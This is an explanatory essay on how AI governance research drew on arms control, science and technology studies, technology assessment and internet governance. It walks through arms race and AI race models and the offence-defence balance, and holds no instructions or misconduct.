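# Where AI governance research came from: arms control, science and technology studies, technology assessment, and internet and cyber governance

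## AI governance and the older fields it drew on

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It took shape as a research field between about 2013 and 2018. By then, other fields had spent decades studying how rival states can limit dangerous weapons, how a society can steer a technology while it is still new, and who should run a network that no government owns. Many ideas in AI governance have counterparts in those fields. AI governance researchers borrowed some of these ideas and acknowledged the source, worked out others again for themselves, and left some useful research unused.

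The definition of AI governance used here comes from *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford. Dafoe described the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He placed the field, which deals with the institutions and surroundings in which people build and use AI, alongside AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build it. By "advanced AI" he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, a bar that ordinary commercial systems have since passed.

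Dafoe compared the agenda's three parts to building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do and how fast it will improve, much as a builder asks about the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to the builders, residents and businesses who want different things, and "ideal governance" to the master plan. The nuclear comparisons are mostly in the second part, where Dafoe asked whether AI might threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or shift the balance between attack and defence.

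In his preface, Dafoe says the document concentrates on extreme risks, partly because he wrote it for readers who put such risks first. Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Others use the term "AI governance" more broadly, as Dafoe did in *AI Governance*, a later chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He defined it there as both the policies, norms, laws and institutions that actually shape AI and the aspiration that these should promote good decisions.

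### How the field formed

Worry about the social effects of AI is nearly as old as AI. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) traced it to pioneers such as Norbert Wiener and to two specialist journals, *AI & Society* (1987) and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (1992). He judged that neither journal won a strong and lasting place in the debate. From about 2012, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought machines close to human performance in recognising images and speech and in translating text, and public attention followed.

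Much of the early work on extreme risks came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a small institute at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. In 2013 the institute issued a mathematical model of a race to build AI, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that making very capable machines act on human values would be both hard and important. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders included physicists and entrepreneurs, launched an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began making grants in this area the same year, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

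The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Dafoe as its founding director. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* dates its mission to 2016. In 2017 Dafoe taught a seminar at Yale on the global politics of AI and finished a first draft of the agenda; version 1.0 came out in August 2018. Earlier that year Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and a large group of co-authors had published a report on malicious uses of AI. The institute's Oxford faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI continues as an independent non-profit.

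A second group was forming at the same time, with little of Oxford's interest in superhuman machines. Its researchers studied biased or opaque algorithms and held their own conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. Engineers' associations and governments joined in, and the White House published a report on the future of AI in 2016. Brundage counted all of this as AI governance. One group may have known a literature that the other ignored, so any claim about which older ideas "the field" used has to specify the group.

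### The older fields

Nuclear strategy began in 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Strategists had to work out what military force was for when a war might destroy both sides. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to avert them. Arms control grew out of the same circle around 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out its central idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), that even enemies can share an interest in limiting or reshaping their weapons to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for.

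Governments in the 1950s had few channels for discussing nuclear weapons with their Cold War rivals, and scientists opened some of their own. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the nuclear danger in 1955, and in 1957 researchers from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences became the best-known case of diplomacy by scientists.

Science and technology studies (STS) began in the 1960s and 1970s, when sociologists and historians started to question science and study how people make scientific knowledge and machines. They disputed the view that technology develops by its own logic and then affects society from outside. Responsible innovation grew out of this tradition, largely through debates about nanotechnology in the 2000s. Its proponents ask researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include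 the public and change course when necessary.

Technology assessment grew out of a practical problem in the US Congress. Members had to vote on supersonic aircraft and missile defences while most of the technical experts worked for the executive branch and the contractors. In 1972 Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of new technologies. It stopped funding the office in 1995. By then several European countries had copied the idea, and Brundage noted that two of them, the Netherlands and Denmark, became pioneers in involving ordinary citizens in assessments.

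Internet governance research dates from the late 1990s. Someone had to assign names and addresses on a worldwide network, and no treaty specified who. In 1998 the United States backed ICANN, a private non-profit corporation, for the job, and the arrangement was a main dispute at a United Nations summit held in two stages, in 2003 and 2005. Scholars took an interest because firms, engineers and civil society groups were making rules alongside governments.

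Cybersecurity has older technical roots, but the Morris worm did much to make it a policy issue. In November 1988 this self-copying program disabled a sizeable share of the machines then on the internet. The US Department of Defense responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. How to tell defenders about a flaw without also telling attackers has been an awkward question ever since.

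These fields were always connected. The bombing of Hiroshima gave rise to the nuclear strategists and, according to Brundage, also intensified scientists' debate about their social responsibility, which was one of the influences on later work on governing science. The same idea could therefore have reached AI governance through more than one field.

### Borrowing, reinvention and omission

Resemblance between two ideas is weak evidence that one came from the other, so a claim about origins needs other support. Someone who has never read any international relations but thinks hard about two states building powerful machines may well arrive at the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

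A borrowing is an idea that AI researchers took over with acknowledgement, and it is the easiest case to establish because a footnote is often enough evidence. Dafoe's agenda, for instance, raises the security of nuclear retaliation and cites a RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on AI and nuclear war, and an article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how new technology exposes nuclear arsenals to attack. These citations prove that Dafoe knew the literature, but not that his argument depends on it, since academics also cite work that their arguments don't need.

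Reinvention, where someone works out an idea again without drawing on the earlier literature, is much harder to show because the evidence is what a paper leaves out. A missing citation may only mean a short reference list. Dafoe warned that some of his sentences "summarize a large body of thought" and that he had left many connections unstated. A convincing case for reinvention would need the same idea in the older and newer work, no citation, and no sign that the author had encountered the older work in a classroom or through a colleague.

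An omission is a relevant literature that researchers did not use. Claiming one requires showing that the literature was available and would have helped, since otherwise almost everything a field did not use would count as an omission.

A researcher's training shows what they had almost certainly read, and their acknowledgements show whom they talked to. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks the international relations scholars Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager and a former US Secretary of the Navy, Richard Danzig, alongside AI researchers such as Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Strategic ideas could therefore have reached the agenda in many ways, even if its footnotes don't cite them.

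The third kind of evidence, what people say about their own sources, is the most direct but also the most open to hindsight and self-interest. Anders Sandberg, a long-time member of the Oxford institute, described his *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) as an oral history that would be neither unbiased nor complete. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with the Soviet collapse of 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on keeping nuclear weapons and materials out of the wrong hands. Open Philanthropy wrote that stories like this "help inspire and inform" its own grants, though it called AI a very different technology. This is good evidence that the funder took a model of philanthropy from the nuclear field, but thin evidence that anyone adopted the theory of arms control.

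The most useful statement of the opposing view is in Brundage's dissertation, where he wrote that AI governance had little connection to existing scholarly frameworks for governing science and technology, and that it and responsible innovation had developed mostly independently. He knew both fields well, but his dissertation set out to join them, so its argument depended on their being separate. His remark also does not cover nuclear strategy.

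### Two careers

Dafoe's background seems at first to show one field feeding another. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, a biographical page, describes him as a Yale professor before 2016 who worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for war. A scholar with that training would already have known about the security dilemma.

In February 2025 Dafoe told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had begun his doctorate at Cornell, in one of the leading departments for the social construction of technology. This school within science and technology studies explains a technology's form by the choices and interests of the people involved. Dafoe wanted to explain very large patterns, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He was told that this was "technological determinism", a position that nobody serious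 held. He disagreed, and still does. He thinks a new technology creates new possibilities, and military and economic competition forces everyone to pursue them.

Dafoe's publication list is consistent with this account. It includes a 2006 conference paper written with Trevor Pinch, one of the founders of the constructivist school, and a 2015 article on technological determinism in *Science, Technology & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. The podcast host described Dafoe's thesis as a study of determinism, perhaps with the 2015 article in mind, but the list shows a 2012 Berkeley dissertation titled *Resolve, Reputation, and War*.

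Dafoe knew the main answer STS offered and thought it wrong for the questions he cared about, so ignorance cannot explain why he made little use of the field where he did. This is still an omission in the sense used here, but it should be judged differently from the neglect of a literature that nobody had read.

Miles Brundage came from science policy. According to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, he had worked at the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research. He took his doctorate at Arizona State University in a programme on the human and social dimensions of science and technology, where David Guston, a central figure in responsible innovation, chaired his committee.

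Miles Brundage was in contact with Oxford by April 2014, when Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, called him to learn about responsible innovation and its bearing on catastrophic risks from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) records that a colleague had suggested the call because Brundage worked in that field and knew a lot about the institute. At least two people there therefore knew of responsible innovation four years before the agenda appeared. The institute offered Brundage a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal, according to *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (ASU News, 2017). Brundage says he worked there from 2016 to 2018 and then at OpenAI until 2024.

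He continued to draw on his time in Arizona. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler, a member of his dissertation committee, ran a workshop on AI using scenario planning, a method his field had long favoured. But his assessment in the dissertation suggests that most of his colleagues did not take up the wider framework.

### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

Most objections to carrying older ideas over to AI rest on two properties of the technology.

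Many technologies, including nuclear energy, are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Arms control depends on whether these uses can be separated, because an agreement must distinguish what the parties may keep from what they must give up, and each side must be able to check that the other has complied. A missile silo has no civilian use, so a satellite photograph can show much of what the other side needs to verify. Enrichment plants are harder to judge because they can supply power stations or bombs, but a bomb still needs particular materials that inspectors can weigh. A single AI model may plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army, and the building that houses it looks the same from outside in either case. Dafoe concluded that arms control is especially difficult for technologies whose uses are inseparable in this way.

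AI governance borrowed the term "general-purpose technology" from economics. Dafoe's handbook chapter cites the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in the 1990s to help explain long-run growth. Dafoe defines such a technology as one that provides a valuable input to many processes and enables important complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Brundage reported that Richard Lipsey and colleagues, who also required a fairly distinct technological core, found only about two dozen cases in all of history. He doubted that AI has such a core, because it covers methods as different as tree search and neural networks, though some economists have argued that deep learning alone qualifies as a general-purpose technology.

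Brundage distinguished two meanings of "general": AI can be general because people apply it across the whole economy, as they do electricity, or because a single system can perform many tasks without modification. His example of the second was GPT-2, a text-generating model that could produce poetry, computer code or disinformation. OpenAI released it in stages in 2019, and when the largest version came out that November, it was running on a public website in less than an hour. Controls on a finished product have very little time to work in such a case.

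AI's generality also makes it harder to use any method that begins by listing a technology's effects. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) drew on consultations with experts and anticipated fake media as a class of danger, but it did not anticipate pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted, some of which appeared while the report was still being written. Brundage still thought some foresight was possible. If AI can eventually do a wide range of tasks, governments and firms can choose to advance some of them, in agriculture or mental health for example, which makes part of the future easier to predict.

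The technology AI is compared to affects which questions researchers ask. If it is compared to the atomic bomb, the obvious questions concern treaties and inspectors. Dafoe's handbook chapter compares it to steam engines, railways and computers, which raises questions about growth, lost livelihoods and the rise and fall of great powers. No arms control treaty ever limited electricity, but AI differs from electricity in a way that keeps the nuclear comparison relevant. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but training one takes a great deal of computing power, which few organisations have. When Brundage was writing, Google Brain and DeepMind routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, while researchers elsewhere used a few dozen at most.

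## Models of arms races applied to AI

If AI is like a weapon, the competition to build it may be like an arms race, and arms races have a mathematical theory. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began the theory while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, connects it with a common view that the war started because armament on one side had forced the other to arm.

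### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the levels of arms held by two hostile countries. Richardson described how they change over time with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the upper equation, dx/dt is how fast the first country adds to its arms. The term ky is its reaction to the other country's arms, so a large k means that it builds a lot in response to each weapon the other country has. The term −ax represents fatigue, meaning that the more arms a country has, the more their cost holds it back. The constant g stands for grievances unrelated to weapons, such as resentment of a treaty, and is negative if the country is content. In the lower equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second country.

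If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs fear and both countries' arms settle at stable levels. If ab is less than kl and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

If a, b, g and h all equal 1, k and l equal 0.5, and neither country has any arms at first, grievance alone starts each of them building at a rate of 1. Once each has one unit, the rate is 0.5 − 1 + 1, or 0.5. At two units each, it is 1 − 2 + 1, or zero, and the building stops. If k and l are 1.5 instead, the rate is 1.5 at one unit each and 2 at two units, and it keeps rising. It rises because each country reacts more strongly to the other's arms, although their grievances are the same as before.

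Even two contented countries, with g and h both negative, can end up in a runaway race if they react strongly and start with enough weapons. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson suspected that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggressive intentions.

He tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances had the same constants, as he assumed, then plotting the yearly growth in this total against its level should give a straight line. It very nearly did, but the graph had only four points. Smith adds that arms industries and politics inside each country could have produced the same growth, without any country reacting to another. Later researchers found little evidence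 of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 until about 1997, when the relationship broke down around the time that both went nuclear.

Richardson called his equations' treatment of nations a caricature in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), and elsewhere he said that it showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Mathematicians still extend the model. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) applies it to military rivals and adds the time a country takes to react. If that delay exceeds a critical value, the balance can give way to a chronic arms race or to what the paper calls a "powder keg".

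Game theorists modeled countries as choosing whether to arm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game they used most often, each country does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither armed. Most AI race models come from this game-theoretic work, in which players consider what their rivals will do.

### What patent races add

Smith points out that "race" is a misleading word for what Richardson described, since an athletics race has a clear start and finish and an arms race has neither. Economists' models of competition for patents do have a finish line, because the first firm to make the discovery wins the patent. In the simplest versions, the other firms get nothing. Luck affects when the discovery comes, and a firm may be unsure how far its rivals have got.

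Many of the early models were "memoryless", meaning that the knowledge a firm had gained from past research did not affect what it did next (Doraszelski, 2003). In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected that this was hardly a race, because no firm could pull ahead. Once a lead is possible, a follower may drop out even when its chances are almost as good as the leader's, unless it can overtake the leader. Its ability to overtake depends on how research works and on what the firms know about each other.

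These economists worried mainly about money wasted on duplicated research. Their models do not include the possibility that the winner causes a disaster that destroys both itself and its competitors.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute, models that possibility. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

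The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. If µ is close to zero, cutting corners is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

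Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the easiest case, they know nobody's capability, including their own. A laboratory can be in this position if it knows its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is.

If all the teams have chosen the same s and one of them lowers it by a small amount ε, that team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ is at least en. Adding teams reduces safety further because each team is less likely to win, and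 so has less reason to worry about the risk in its own design.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weakest teams take the most risk, with each team choosing a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader can raise its safety level to the gap divided by e before the runner-up would gain by undercutting it, so a larger lead makes the leader safer.

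The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The zero-risk results depend on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the trade-off. More enmity between teams never lowers the risk. Adding teams usually doesn't either, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

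Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in their model. When µ and enmity are both low, though, it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. They suggested building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. They were less hopeful about controlling what teams know, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

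The report's seven references are about the dangers of AI and of spreading information, and none concerns arms races or patent races. By the standard of evidence set out earlier, this makes reinvention plausible but doesn't prove it, because the report is eight pages long and takes its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, from game theory. Richardson is not the obvious missing citation, because the countries in his model build up weapons, whereas these teams give up safety. Research on "races to the bottom", in which competition pushes everyone to take more risk, is a closer precedent.

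The journal *AI & Society* published *Racing to the precipice* in 2016. By then AI governance researchers had a model of their own, which Dafoe cited in his 2018 agenda for the claim that AI not aligned with human values is likely to be much more dangerous if laboratories and countries are racing.

The claim about information does not hold in general. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They varied how "decisive" the race was, meaning how much a small performance lead improves the chance of winning. When states learn about each other, some find they are far apart and relax, while others find they are close and cut back on safety. On balance, public knowledge was less risky than private knowledge unless the race was highly decisive. In the 2013 model, the highest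 score wins by any margin, which makes the race as decisive as possible and probably explains much of the difference.

### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), draws on older models of arms races and patent races and discusses what each leaves out. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the result as combining the security dilemma with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of innovation races.

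In the model, two states are learning about a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up in every period, and can wait or deploy any version up to its knowledge level. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build understands it less well and is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. This danger disappears at level 3, so a state can benefit from waiting if its rival waits too. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, losing the contest reduces it by e, and winning leaves it unchanged. Since e is always below 1, both states would rather lose the contest than suffer a disaster.

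The best-known result is that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one worked case, enmity is 0.3 and each deployment of a state's most powerful version has some chance of ending in disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back from their most powerful versions. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy them only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy them at every stage. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but increase the overall danger, since it would tempt both states into deployments they had been avoiding. This is called "risk compensation", and a familiar example would be drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

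Safety research can still help, because below the threshold the states are already acting as recklessly as they can, and any further improvement reduces the danger. Rivals who are more hostile to each other reach that point sooner, so safety work is more likely to help between enemies than between mild competitors. Stafford and colleagues also calculated these results for the best case, in which the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, and real rivals may not do so.

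The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the risk depends on how far apart the competitors are. A state that is far behind gives up, and a state that is level can wait. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning, though only if it cuts corners. If enmity is high and even this laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, the risk falls when it catches up. Otherwise the risk rises. Hatz lists the danger of closely matched competitors among the paper's insights, but in the model, closing the gap raises the risk under some conditions and lowers it under others.

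Basing a policy on this would be rash. Stafford and colleagues warned against concluding that other countries should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull further ahead, and thought that reducing enmity might work better. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of one line of technology.

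### Does AI competition fit the models?

Unlike governments that buy arms, companies that spend money on AI hope to earn it back with a profit. This is a serious problem for Richardson's model because revenue would reduce fatigue. If it lowered a and b from 1 to 0.4 in the example where spending settled, ab would be 0.16, less than the kl of 0.25, and spending would grow without limit even though nobody had become more afraid. Profitable spending could also grow without a rival, so rising investment is poor evidence of a race.

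This objection mostly doesn't apply to the newer models, because they leave out spending. Stafford and colleagues fixed the speed of research and treated effort as free to focus on the decision to deploy. Commercial returns are a different problem for these models, because coming second in a market can still be worth a lot. Economists' usual prediction that competing firms will overspend on research depends on the winner taking everything, and the AI models also give a special prize to whoever is first. In the 2013 model, no one loses customers by selling something unsafe, and the only penalty for carelessness is the disaster itself.

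Many of the competitors in the AI race are firms. The "teams" in the 2013 report could be companies or countries, which makes the model easy to apply but hard to check, because enmity between two companies presumably differs from enmity between two nuclear powers. The 2022 model is explicitly about states. A government may also want different things from the companies within its borders, and neither model includes that possibility.

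It is also unclear what would end the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race to build AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Its editors did not impose a common definition of that goal or of "race", and they pointed to another article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. If there is no single moment of victory, the contest looks more like Richardson's endless rivalry than a patent race. Stafford and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions about how the race ends were crucial.

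Scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that scholars tend to reject the label because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Many prefer "technology race". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2018 and argued that the word "race" may itself cause racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh made this criticism despite his connection to the 2013 report, where he is one of two people thanked for helpful discussions.

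The models lend some support to their worry. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper, notes that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. Talk of a race could easily cause that mistake. But a company losing customers to a competitor will feel pressure whatever the competition is called. Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful even where they fail, because they give researchers precise terms for describing how AI is different.

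Brundage and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Brundage argues that rivalry is already making companies cut corners on safety and security, much as the 2013 model predicts. Kreps thinks that a long period in which each side is guessing what the other can do is the greater danger, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Both chapters rely on expert judgement rather than testing a model. Smith similarly complained that game theorists in the older literature tended to illustrate their mathematics with historical examples, while Richardson's followers at least tried to fit theirs to data.

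## Deterrence, the security dilemma and the balance of offence and defence

In the race models, competitors can hurry or cut corners, but they can't attack a rival's laboratory. Nuclear strategists worried mostly about attack, and AI governance researchers later drew one of their most disputed proposals from the strategists' theory of deterrence.

### Threats and fear

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening consequences that would outweigh the gain. A country's threat to fight for its own territory is easy to believe. During the Cold War, the United States promised to fight for Western Europe, which was harder to believe because doing so could have brought Soviet missiles down on American cities. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that such a promise requires a government to have military strength, intend to fight, and convince others of that intention.

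He thought a threat could work even if carrying it out would be terrible for the country that made it, as long as the other side believed it. In the same way, drivers brake for a pedestrian who steps out against the lights, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian much more than the driver.

Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, list three ways of making a threat believable. A government can limit its own freedom to back down, for example by stationing troops where an invader would have to kill them. It can change its future payoffs, for example by publicly staking its reputation on carrying out the threat, so that it would lose more by backing down. Or it can manipulate risk by making what Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called "the threat that leaves something to chance". For example, a government that would never choose nuclear war may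 still send warships into a confrontation that could escalate into one.

Deterrence can also fail when nobody wants a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 10 to each of two countries. A country that strikes first gets 6, a country that suffers the first strike gets 0, and both get 3 if they strike together. Each prefers peace, but does better to strike if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to attack. A country that puts the chance at 30% will wait. But it may then reason that the other country is making the same calculation and might strike out of fear. That raises its estimate, and the other country can reason the same way. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this "multiplier" effect could lead even two rational players who understood their predicament to attack.

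Strategists proposed removing the advantage of striking first. If both countries keep missiles in submarines or hardened silos that can survive an attack, a war might turn out the same for each of them whoever started it. Waiting is then the better choice unless war is certain. This ability to hit back after an attack is called a second-strike capability. Oddly, it implies that protecting missiles makes both sides safer, while protecting cities can be dangerous because it weakens the other side's power to retaliate.

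### Jervis's four cases

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when one country's attempt to protect itself threatens others. Bars on the windows of a house alarm only burglars, but some defences can also be used to attack. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, compared countries to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit has a reason to chase one first. The less a country would lose if others cheated, the more it can trust them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel to see what an aggressor intended, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on several sides.

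Jervis's answer depended on two things. One was whether attack or defence had the advantage, which he split into two questions. The first is whether a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces. If it does, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. This corresponds to small values of k and l in Richardson's equations. Jervis was not surprised that Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914, when leaders believed that attack had the advantage. The second question is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. It matters most in a crisis, and here Jervis drew on Schelling's work on surprise attack.

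The other thing was whether a country could tell its neighbour's defensive forces from offensive ones. Jervis combined the two into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even contented states arm like aggressors and may strike first. Europe before 1914 came close, as its leaders saw things. | Arming still alarms others, but several states can be fairly secure at once. Most of history is nearest to this. |
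| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | A state can protect itself without threatening others, but aggression may pay. Jervis imagined missile submarines that an enemy could easily hunt down. | Doubly stable. Jervis's nuclear example was missile submarines that no enemy could find. |

Submarines suited Jervis's argument because one side's submarine missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines at sea, so each country can build as many as it likes without forcing a response. He added that this held only if neither side took limited nuclear war seriously. A government that thought it could get its way by firing a few missiles could use the same submarines for aggression as well as defence.

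The case of 1914 is a problem for using the theory to make predictions. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Europe could have been in the safest of the four worlds if its governments had understood this, but they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous one.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics within security studies have long complained that the offence–defence balance has no agreed definition and cannot be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann answered both criticisms in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition is clear enough, but calculating the ratio requires predicting how a war would go, which the general staffs of 1914 failed to do even though they had every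 reason to get it right.

Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether there is a meaningful offence-defence balance that substantially affects how likely or severe wars are. He also described a dispute over Jervis's other variable. Some scholars hope that a state can show peaceful intentions by its choice of forces, while "offensive realists" think this will fail because aggressors will imitate the signals.

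Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, avoided part of this trouble by asking narrower questions, tying each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Both were at the Future of Humanity Institute, but they published the paper in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They clearly borrowed their starting point from Jervis and from Glaser and Kaufmann, whom they cited throughout, but they also tried to correct flaws in what they borrowed.

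### From a fixed balance to scaling

A familiar way to state the balance is that an attacker must spend, say, $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this ratio may not hold as both sides invest more, so $6 million may not overcome $2 million of defence. For example, a complete border wall is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half the border, which is easy to walk around. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore wrote the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of what the attacker and the defender invest, and asked what happens as both investments grow.

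They applied this first to invasions. In the version they plotted, a border has ten points where an attacker might strike, and the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage at a point to break through there. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. By their formula, if each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two units each, 1.2 units break through, but this falls to 0.8 with four units each and to zero with five.

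Their other main case was the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that only the attacker finds a given flaw is p(1 − p), so the attacker can expect to hold 100p(1 − p) zero days. This is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. Tools that raise p equally for both sides therefore help the attacker until p reaches 0.5 and the defender after that.

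The figure of 100 is illustrative, and Garfinkel and Dafoe drew their own graphs for ten flaws. In their simple model, they assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. If both sides use similar automated tools, they might well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But if programmers add flaws faster than the defender finds them, the defender never catches up. Garfinkel and Dafoe also count a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores the time needed to write a fix and get people to install it.

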